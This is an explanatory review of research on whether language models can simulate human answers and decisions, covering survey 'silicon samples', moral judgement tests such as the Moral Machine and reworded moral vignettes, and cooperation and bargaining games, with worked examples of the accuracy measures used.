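# How Well Language Models Simulate Human Decisions in Different Domains

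## What it means to simulate a human decision

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text records what people believe, buy, quarrel over and choose. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether models can simulate people, which means using a model's answers to predict what people would answer or do. Simulation is attractive mainly because an experiment that takes months with human participants takes minutes with a model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) lists Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among the companies that already market synthetic respondents, in some cases as a replacement for human ones.

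The early proposals were fairly modest. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real American survey respondents. They coined the term "silicon sample" for the answers a model gives when told to answer as members of a described population. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) reran classic laboratory studies with invented participants. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed treating the model as a *Homo silicus* on which economists could try out ideas before confirming them with people.

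Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) later made a much broader claim in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote that Centaur, a language model they had trained further on 160 psychology experiments, can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Taken literally, that covers nearly everything a psychologist, an economist or a market researcher could ask. It also covers many domains, which are classes of decisions that share a subject and a structure, such as moral dilemmas, gambles or purchases. Nobody can test every domain, so the claim depends on success in the tested domains carrying over to the rest.

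### How a simulation is run

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, followed the usual procedure. They started with 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. For each one they wrote a persona, a description of the person or group that the model is to answer as, using 14 facts that included age, job, religion, ethnicity and the language spoken at home. The prompt contained the setting (it is 2020, and a researcher has come to visit), the persona, the questions with their numbered options, and the format of the reply, a question number followed by a digit. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, answer as each persona 30 times because a model picks its words partly at random.

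A researcher can also ask the model about a group directly, without simulating each person in it. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a population to the model and asks what percentage would choose each option, say 30% for option A and 70% for option B. It does this with instruction-tuned models, such as the familiar chatbots, which have been trained further to follow instructions as an assistant. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, it uses the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter.

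At the other extreme, a digital twin is a language model that receives one real person's earlier answers and has to predict that person's new ones. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe prompts that contain a whole archive of someone's survey responses and interview transcripts.

These choices can change the results a good deal. Cummins took 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans, and simulated them in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of personal detail, and whether the questions were asked together or one at a time. The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people and at anywhere from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. With so few people, the human correlation is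 uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45), but the simulated range is far wider. The most accurate set-up gave 0.24, and raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

A model can also match human results because its training text already contained the test's questions or results, a problem called contamination. A model that reproduces a famous experiment may only be repeating that text. For this reason, Aher and colleagues wrote new variants of three of their four experiments, and Horton and colleagues translated and reworded one of theirs. Such precautions are uncommon. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared the model's predictions with human predictions on novel scenarios.

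### Groups, individuals and effects

The most common target is a group's response distribution, meaning the share of people who give each possible answer. To score it one needs a distance between two distributions, and the simplest is total variation distance: half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. With human shares p and simulated shares q,

TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Suppose 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B, while the model's answers split 60/40. The shares differ by 0.2 on each option, and half the sum of those differences is 0.2. This means that one in five simulated people would have to switch answers for the two distributions to match.

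On a scale from 1 to 5, half the people might answer 1 and half 5, while the model always answers 3. The human and simulated averages are then both 3, so comparing only the averages would show no error. The total variation distance, however, is ½ × (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1, the worst possible value, because no person gave the model's answer.

The measure ignores how far apart the options are. If everyone answers 5, a model that always answers 4 scores as badly as one that always answers 1. Cummins instead used Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the simulated answers would have to move to match the real ones. He also calculated the distance between two random halves of the human sample, which is a sensible baseline for any such score. On the just-world scale, that distance was 0.05, compared with an average of 0.19 between simulated and real answers.

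The second worked example is an extreme case of under-dispersion, in which simulated answers vary less than human answers. Milder cases are common. In the Singapore study, the simulated averages differed from the human ones by about 0.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), which is tolerable for some purposes. But the simulated answers had less than a quarter of the spread of the human answers, and on seven of the 19 moral questions every simulated respondent gave the same answer.

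A simulation can match a group's answers without accurately predicting each person's, as Argyle and colleagues noted. Suppose 70% of a town would vote yes. A simulation that randomly assigns yes to 70% of residents and no to the rest matches the town's split, but it is right about any given resident only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Guessing yes for everyone would be right 70% of the time. In Singapore, simulated answers agreed with those of the real person each persona was based on about 40% of the time.

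Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested individual prediction with more information about each respondent. They gave three open-weight models each respondent's answers to as many as 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict 14 others. The best model was right 52.1% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer scored 46.6%, and a random forest, a standard statistical method that learned from about 960 respondents to the same survey, scored 58.3%. The best model therefore used some information about the individual, but its improvement over guessing the most common answer was only about half that of the random forest.

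A treatment effect is the difference in answers or behaviour that an experimental change causes. If average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without a message and 65 with it, the effect is five points. A model that predicts 50 and 55 gets the effect exactly right, even though both predictions are ten points too low. A model that predicts 62 in both cases is within three points of each average but predicts no effect.

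Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this pattern in real data. Their main test used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate messages or none. On individual answers, three language models had errors 1.07 times as large as those of ordinary regressions fitted to the human data. On treatment effects, their errors were 2.1 times as large. Across countries, error on answers and error on effects had a rank correlation of 0.10. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that best fitted the answers of people who saw no message, error on effects went up in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The three models were small, cheap and well behind the best of 2026, so better models may make smaller errors. The advice to check effects directly would still hold, because it follows from the arithmetic.

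Even very accurate answers can mislead if their errors differ between groups. Hullman and colleagues report a demonstration in which using 90% accurate labels in a regression biased the estimated effect by roughly 30%. Predictions that are slightly too high for one group and slightly too low for the other are enough to cause this bias.

A model can correctly predict the direction of a treatment effect but fail to reproduce the effect when simulating participants. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested both abilities using 30 classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when asked directly for the direction of each effect. When simulated participants acted out the experiments and the researchers compared the outcomes, the best score was 0.453. Zheng and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose an intervention raises the chance that a person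 believes cooperation is worthwhile from 1/4 to 3/4, and the simulated participants hold exactly the same beliefs. The people cooperate if and only if they believe it is worthwhile, so their cooperation rate also rises from 1/4 to 3/4. The simulated participants always cooperate, perhaps because assistant training favours it, so the intervention has no effect on their cooperation rate.

The problem is worse when people interact. In the second example, two players choose 0 or 1 and try to match. When one player is told what the other chose, a person copies that choice, while a simulated player picks the opposite. Every player, human or simulated, still picks 1 half the time, so the total variation distance between the human and simulated distributions of any single choice is 0. Yet the information raises the probability of matching from 1/2 to 1 among people and lowers it from 1/2 to 0 in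 the simulation.

### How close the human data come to a decision

"Human behaviour" covers quite different kinds of record. A stated value, such as an answer to whether divorce is ever justifiable, is the furthest from a decision. A judgement of someone else's act is closer. In a 1986 survey item that Horton and colleagues put to a model, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and about 82% of human respondents called this unfair or very unfair. A hypothetical choice is closer still, such as whether the respondent would divert a train that is about to kill five people towards two others. All of these are stated answers that have no consequences for the respondent.

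In an incentivised choice, people receive the outcome of the option they pick, so someone who picks a coin flip for $12 over a certain $5 gets either $12 or nothing. Observed behaviour comes closest to a real decision. It includes purchases at a till and the hiring decisions in a field experiment that Horton and colleagues also simulated. In that experiment, employers facing a minimum wage shifted towards workers who already commanded higher pay.

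The order matters because what people say is a poor guide to what they do. In Li and Ji's human data, belief about climate change and climate-friendly action correlated at only 0.11. In the simulated data, the correlation was 0.39 with a plain prompt and 0.75 with a prompt that had the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. The models seem to infer people's actions partly from their beliefs, which evidently works badly here. Their errors were above 40 points out of 100 for action, compared with 15 to 18 for belief and policy support. Hu and colleagues likewise found that models matched stated opinions better than choices.

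Stated answers are the right data for someone forecasting a poll, because they are what the poll measures. Someone forecasting sales needs to test the model against sales, even if it closely matches people's attitudes to the product. The ordering describes only the human side, because the model produces text in every case and never has its own money at stake.

### Tests of a model's values and tests of simulation

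Many benchmarks with "moral" or "values" in the title have little to do with simulation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) separates normative benchmarks, which score a model's outputs against a moral standard, from descriptive ones, which compare them with the answers of real populations. Only descriptive benchmarks are relevant to simulation, and the same behavior can raise a model's score on one kind and lower it on the other. For example, the Singapore survey asked whether claiming benefits one is not entitled to can be justified, on a scale where 1 means never. People averaged 2.51, while the simulated respondents all answered 1, which is hard to fault morally but predicts the human answers poorly.

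The same goes for facts. When Aher and colleagues had several recent models simulate members of the public guessing obscure quantities, most of the invented participants gave the correct melting point of aluminium, 660 degrees centigrade.

*Position* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that existing moral benchmarks mostly test whether models reproduce human values and seldom whether they apply moral principles correctly. The objection seems fair when people take moral advice from a chatbot, but a model that simulates people also has to predict how they misapply those principles.

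Training a model to be a good assistant may therefore make it worse at simulating people, at least in some domains. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base models and their assistant-trained versions predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games played over several rounds. The base model was the better predictor nearly ten times as often as its assistant-trained version. In one-shot games and choices between lotteries, where people more often do what theory recommends, the assistant-trained versions predicted better.

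## Moral judgements and dilemmas

Most tests of moral judgement take one of two forms. In one, people and models rate a described act, such as copying a classmate's exam answers, on a scale from very wrong to very right. In the other, they choose between two outcomes, often deciding which of two groups of people survives. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the model for a verdict, 66 used a fixed set of cases, and 52 scored the verdicts against a reference answer, for example from crowd workers or experts. Just over half used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, and 14 used cases from real life.

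Normative and descriptive tests can be hard to tell apart. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Critics objected that its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement, when it could at best represent the judgements in its data.

### Rating described acts

In the best-known result in favour of simulation, Dillion and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies, ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.95, and the match held across ages and genders. Many readers took this as a sign that models could stand in for participants, at least in structured tasks like this one. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models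 cannot replace human research participants* that moral psychology needs human subjects.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test of the result by rewording 30 of the scenarios so that few words changed but the meaning changed a lot. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, which is built on that Llama model. People and models were both told that some acts would seem bizarre and that the strange words were not errors.

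One original item described someone cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him". The reworded version changed one letter, making the purpose "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rating rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating after rewording |
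|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Rewording changed the sign of the average human rating on eight of the 30 items, but it never changed the sign of GPT-4o-mini's average. People rated a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35, while the model rated it 3.81, almost the same as a campaign for wrongfully convicted ones. Some changes did affect the model's ratings. Its rating for setting lethal traps rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when the victims were rats instead of stray cats, but people thought the rat traps were fine (1.24). Centaur's extra training made little difference, as its results are very close to those of the Llama model it is built on. Schröder and colleagues attribute the pattern to models generalising to similar wording,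 which may not have a similar meaning.

The near-perfect correlations on the original items are less impressive than they look, because the human averages fall into two separate clusters, with bad acts between −3.49 and −1.96 and good acts between 2.40 and 3.40. Rating every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would give a correlation of 0.99 with these averages. A model can therefore achieve a near-perfect correlation on these 30 items just by telling good acts from bad ones. The full set of 464 may have included more intermediate cases.

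The drop after rewording is somewhat less damning for the same reason. Many of the reworded acts have average ratings near the middle of the scale, which makes them harder to predict even for a model that understands every word. People also disagreed about them more. The standard deviation of their ratings was above 2 points on 23 reworded items, compared with three of the originals, and it is hard to know what a participant had in mind when rating someone who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". But the items about the prisoners and the beard are clear, and the models still failed on them.

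### Do newer models do better?

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones probably no longer confuse shaving with shaming. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They tested 14 small open-weight models on pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens (words or pieces of words), such as comforting or mocking a crying child. When the models completed a sentence that classified a phrase as a matter of, for example, morality, etiquette or prudence, their most probable answer matched that of five human annotators 81 to 92% of the time.

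So even small models can usually tell which moral category a short phrase belongs to. But both versions of a pair belong to the same category, so identifying it does not test whether a model would change its rating as much as people do when the wording changes. Running the 30 reworded items on current models would answer that question with little effort.

A model can also understand a change to a dilemma without reacting to it as people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers with the decision-maker's family. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People became 12 percentage points more willing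 to break the rule for family, 10 or 11 points more after the vivid description, and 8 points more when the benefits were spelled out. Most models reacted most strongly to the benefits, which affected people least.

Agreement on the plain version of a dilemma also did not predict agreement on the shifts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer as people (break the rule, keep it, or undecided) on half of the plain dilemmas, and its shifts correlated with the human ones at 0.40 for benefits, 0.20 for suffering and 0.09 for family. OpenHermes 2.5, a much smaller and older model, agreed with people on only 35% of the plain dilemmas, but its shifts correlated at 0.52, 0.61 and 0.18. With 20 dilemmas, each of these correlations could easily be off by 0.4, so they are too imprecise to rank the models. They are still another reason to check effects separately from answers, as Li and Ji's climate experiment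 did.

Other recent results are mixed. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people's quick verdicts on 62% to 88% of 100 dilemmas. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) added emotional but irrelevant images and stories to existing moral tests and found that they could shift models' judgements by over 30%, even in clear-cut cases. Irrelevant things such as the smell of cinnamon rolls also affect people's moral judgements, so this finding alone does not show that models simulate people poorly. A good simulator would be distracted by the same things to the same degree.

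### Choosing who dies

The Moral Machine is the largest collection of human answers to forced choices between deaths. In this experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident and the participant decides which of two groups it spares. The data contain 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios vary nine factors:

- the characters' species, age, gender, fitness and social status
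- how many there are
- whether they are crossing legally
- whether they are passengers or pedestrians
- whether the car must swerve to spare them

Researchers summarise the answers with the average marginal component effect, which measures how much a factor changes the chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. If people choosing between a young group and an elderly group spare the young group 75% of the time and the elderly group 25%, the effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is about what the human data show. An effect of 0 means the factor makes no difference, 1 means it always decides the outcome, and a negative value means the preference is reversed.

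*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four early models on such scenarios and found that their preferences mostly leaned the same way as people's but were more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models. Its rounded values for OpenAI's GPT-4 are a typical example.

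| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-4 gets the direction of five of the six effects right but exaggerates all five. For example, people only slightly prefer to spare pedestrians, doing so about 55% of the time (an effect of 0.1), whereas GPT-4 spares them 75% of the time (an effect of 0.5).

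To get a single score, Ahmad and Takemoto treat the nine effects as coordinates and calculate the straight-line distance between the model and the human average. With model effects m and human effects h,

D = √ Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

One of the six differences in the table is at least 0.4 and the other five are at least 0.3, so the distance is at least about 0.78. A model that decided every case by tossing a coin would have nine effects of zero, and its distance, based on the rounded human values, would be about 1.1 or slightly more. A model that exaggerates an effect can be as far off as one that doesn't show it at all. If the human effect is 0.2, for example, model effects of 0.4 and 0 are equally far from it.

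Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured this distance for 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. Distance fell as size S rose, roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. When the fit allows for differences between model families, a typical model with 10 billion parameters has a distance of about 1.1, no closer to people than the coin, and one with 1,000 billion has a distance of about 0.7. Even the largest models remain well short of the human averages.

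Size explains only half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale). Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, with a fitted advantage of about 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but nearly all the models tested came out in 2024 and 2025, too short a period to show much. Takemoto also had to rely on outside estimates for the size of GPT and Claude models. *MOREBENCH* (2025) graded models' moral reasoning against criteria written by experts in moral philosophy and found that size did not predict the score, so the benefit of size may be specific to matching people's verdicts.

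Individual models can differ greatly from the trend. In the study of 52 models, Claude 3 Opus tended to spare passengers, overweight people and people of low status, against the human preference in all three cases. Updates can also reverse a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash spared passengers about 85% of the time, while a later version spared pedestrians about as often. Anyone who validates a simulation on one version of a model therefore has to repeat the validation when the company replaces that version.

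### What personas change

*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving a model a persona brings it closer to the group the persona describes. The study used 14 personas, such as an older person, a man or a very religious person, and compared each with the matching human subgroup. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all of which are now old.

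Whether a persona brought a model closer to people depended on the model and the persona. GPT-3.5 came closer with 13 of the 14 personas. GPT-4o was at a distance of 0.85 from people in general without a persona, and 0.71 from older people when told to be old. When told to be progressive, it was 1.16 from human progressives, about as far as choices made by coin flip would be from the overall human average. People's choices in the Moral Machine hardly depend on their politics, but GPT-4o's choices varied with the politics of its persona. It favoured people of high social status as a conservative and people of low status as a progressive, although no human subgroup favoured people of low status.

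The model seems to have applied what progressives are known for saying about social status to a question on which they mostly agree with everyone else. A researcher who looked only at these simulated answers would conclude that people's answers to the Moral Machine split along party lines.

### Biases larger than people's

Exaggeration also appears in more realistic dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the assistant version of Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 such dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

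People tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger form of this bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports results for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that one hates but that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

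The other bias is a tendency to answer no whichever way the question is asked, which has no real counterpart in people. For example, if someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem, a model tends to answer no when asked whether they should leave the call to help. It also tends to answer no when asked whether they should stay on the call instead of helping, which contradicts its first answer. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, reversing the question in this way made a difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. A simulation that used only one wording could therefore be close to the human answer or far from it by luck. Averaging the answers to both wordings would cancel this bias, but not the preference for inaction.

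Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Of the three versions of Llama 3.1 they compared, the assistant version showed the biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. The result fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that base models predict people better in repeated games. It also means that Centaur avoids at least one kind of error that ordinary chatbots make, even though it did no better than plain Llama on the reworded acts.

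Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, tested models on general moral principles instead of particular cases. Their questionnaire asks for agreement, from 1 to 7, with nine statements drawn from utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money that others need and one does not. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die so that more can be saved. To cancel out models' preferences for certain numbers or positions, the researchers used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and averaged the answers.

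The 282 human participants averaged 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm. Of the 15 models, 14 gave consistent answers on beneficence, and 11 of those endorsed it more than people did, with Google's small Gemma model as high as 6.14. Eleven models gave consistent answers on harm, and ten of those accepted it less than people did. Larger models came closer to people on beneficence. GPT-4 matched people almost exactly on the five beneficence statements, at 3.64, but scored only 2.04 on the four harm statements, so its match on beneficence was a poor guide to how well it would match on harm.

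The human figures are probably reliable, since a study of 15,420 people in Latin America found very similar averages (3.88 and 3.38). The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact scores matter less than the direction of their errors. In both this study and the one by Cheung and colleagues, models gave more generous answers than people did and were more reluctant to do harm, as one would expect of a well-behaved assistant.

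### Consequences, temptation and disagreement

These answers had no real consequences. The accidents in the Moral Machine were hypothetical. The people who rated copying exam answers at −2.24 had no exam to pass, and some of them may have copied answers themselves. The dilemmas about the common good come closest to temptation because they set the respondent's own interest against other people's, but the sacrifice was still imaginary. Respondents were altruistic about half the time, and would probably be so less often if the sacrifice were real. In that case the models, which were already too altruistic, would be even worse at predicting what people do.

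*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses wrongdoing by a stranger or by someone close to them. It asks a model whether reporting it is right, whether people would report it, and what the model itself would decide. Only the second answer predicts human behaviour, and testing it requires a record of what witnesses did.

People in real situations also have to notice that there is a moral question. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost every test picks out the morally relevant facts for the model, and only one of the 69 papers made the model find them in a stream of raw information. A person who walks past someone in need may not have been paying attention, and a model's verdict on a vignette that supplies the relevant facts cannot predict that.

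Most of the comparisons also use the human average, which hides disagreement. When people rated shaving the elder, their answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 points on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.17 for GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings. The Moral Machine effects are also averages, so an effect of 0.5 for age could mean that everyone spares the young three times out of four, or that three-quarters of people always spare them and a quarter never do. A carmaker therefore couldn't estimate from the effect alone how many customers would object to a rule protecting the young.

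## Cooperation and bargaining games

Players in economic games usually keep the money they earn, so their choices have real stakes, unlike answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas. Researchers can also work out how players would act in each game if they cared only about their own payoff. Simulated players can therefore differ from people by being either nicer or more calculating.

### Four games and how people play them

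In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In this version's payoff table, each cell lists your points first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| You defect | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, 10 instead of 8 if the other cooperates and 5 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet two defectors get only 5 points each, while two cooperators get 8. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. In theory, players should still defect in every round if they know how many rounds they will play. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it cannot encourage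 later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose three players have $5 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. Each player gets back only 67 cents for every dollar they put in, so a selfish player gives nothing. But if all three give everything, they end up with $10 each.

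In the other two games, players divide money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer very little.

People are more cooperative than these predictions, at least at first. In public goods experiments, they typically contribute around half their money in the first round and less as the rounds go on. A common explanation is that many people give only as long as others do. In the prisoner's dilemma data used in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), people cooperated 28.5% of the time even when their opponents kept changing. In dictator games, people keep most of the money but often give some away.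 Offers in ultimatum games are more even because proposers fear rejection. A simulator therefore has to match both how much people cooperate or give and how this changes with the round and the rules. Simulated players should give less in round ten than in round one, and offer more when the other player can refuse.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reviews early attempts, which had mixed results. When Horton and colleagues had GPT-3 divide money, its most advanced version always chose the option that gave the two players the most in total. To match real people, they had to mix simulated players, telling 52% to be selfish, 32% to maximise the total and 15% to care about equality. In the ultimatum game, an early OpenAI model that Aher and colleagues tested refused offers below 10% of the money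 and usually accepted offers of half or more. Its acceptance rate rose gradually in between, as people's does. GPT-4 later passed for human in most of the games that Mei and colleagues tried, but it avoided the purely selfish choices that people often make, such as giving nothing.

### 121 games in Barcelona

Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared three models with people across a whole range of games. The human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014, who played single rounds against random opponents and earned lottery tickets for their points. Two players who both cooperated always got 10 points each, and two who both defected got 5 each. The other two payoffs varied:

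- S, what a cooperator gets against a defector, ran from 0 to 10
- T, what a defector gets against a cooperator, ran from 5 to 15

This gives 121 games. When T is above 10 and S below 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When T is below 10 and S above 5, cooperating is best whatever the other player does. The rest include the stag hunt, where cooperating is best only if the other player also cooperates, and the snowdrift game, where it is best to do the opposite of the other player.

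The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and a 7B model from Mistral, all small and open-weight. Each played every game 20 times without a persona. The last column of the table is the square root of the average squared difference between model and human cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across games | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
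| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama | 40% | 0.89 | 18 |
| Qwen | 57% | 0.79 | 25 |
| Mistral | 72% | 0.70 | 30 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 |

Llama did clearly better than the equilibrium, which has almost the right average but is often far off in individual games. Qwen was closer to the equilibrium (a correlation of 0.93) than to people. An error of 18 points is still large for anyone who needs the cooperation rate in a particular game. Some of that error is due to chance, because 20 plays give only a rough estimate of a model's rate.

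Llama's result also depended on how the researchers prompted it and filtered its answers. When they asked only for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. They then asked for long answers, guided the model through the possible outcomes step by step, and used Qwen to reject answers with logical or arithmetical mistakes. They chose the versions of these prompts that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. People also cooperated most in those games, so this selection pushed the models towards the human pattern in that part of the grid, but it cannot explain the fit in the rest.

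One of the corrections is questionable. The models often defected to beat the other player, even when this hurt both, so the researchers added that only a player's own points mattered. But some people also play to beat the other player. An earlier analysis of the festival data sorted the players into five types, and the largest, with 30% of them, was "envious". These players cooperated only if S was at least T, meaning that cooperating could not leave them behind the other player. Llama showed a similar pattern despite the added instruction, but correcting rivalry as if it were a misunderstanding could easily remove behavior that the simulation should reproduce.

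The researchers then had Llama play 320 new games, with S and T between 0 and 20. It cooperated at high rates when S was at least T, except when both were near zero, where its choices looked random. When S was smaller than T, it cooperated much less if T was also above 10, the reward for mutual cooperation.

These predictions differ from the equilibrium in ways that an experiment could detect. In the snowdrift game, for example, the equilibrium is a mixture in which cooperating and defecting pay equally well. With R for the reward for mutual cooperation and P for the payoff from mutual defection, the share of cooperators is

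x = (P − S) / (R − T − S + P)

For a new game with S = 12 and T = 14, this gives (5 − 12) / (10 − 14 − 12 + 5) = 7/11, or 64% cooperation. Llama's cooperation rates were closer to 0% or 100%, and they were low in that part of the grid. The researchers registered a design for testing the new games on people but had not yet run it, so the "predict" in their title refers to unchecked forecasts. The new games had no human results that a model could have memorised, whereas those for the original 121 games had been public for years.

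### Playing the same opponent again

Repeated games can test how a player reacts to the other player's earlier moves, which a single question cannot. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play 1,224 ten-round games against each other. They then examined two games closely, adding simple scripted opponents.

The first game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs shown above. GPT-4 started by cooperating, and it kept cooperating against a player that always cooperated. When the other player defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. This earned it 90 points instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating, but it reduced the two players' combined total from 154 to 100. Changing the wording, the option labels or the cover story made little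 difference. GPT-4 did cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and earlier experiments had found that people also become more forgiving when told this.

In the second game, the Battle of the Sexes, two players choose between football and ballet and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7, and if both choose ballet, the points are reversed. People often take turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it more points, so the two matched only half the time. It could correctly predict the partner's next move from round five onwards, but it took turns only when prompted to make that prediction before choosing. A model that can predict what people will do may still play differently from them, much as in Zheng and colleagues' simulated experiments.

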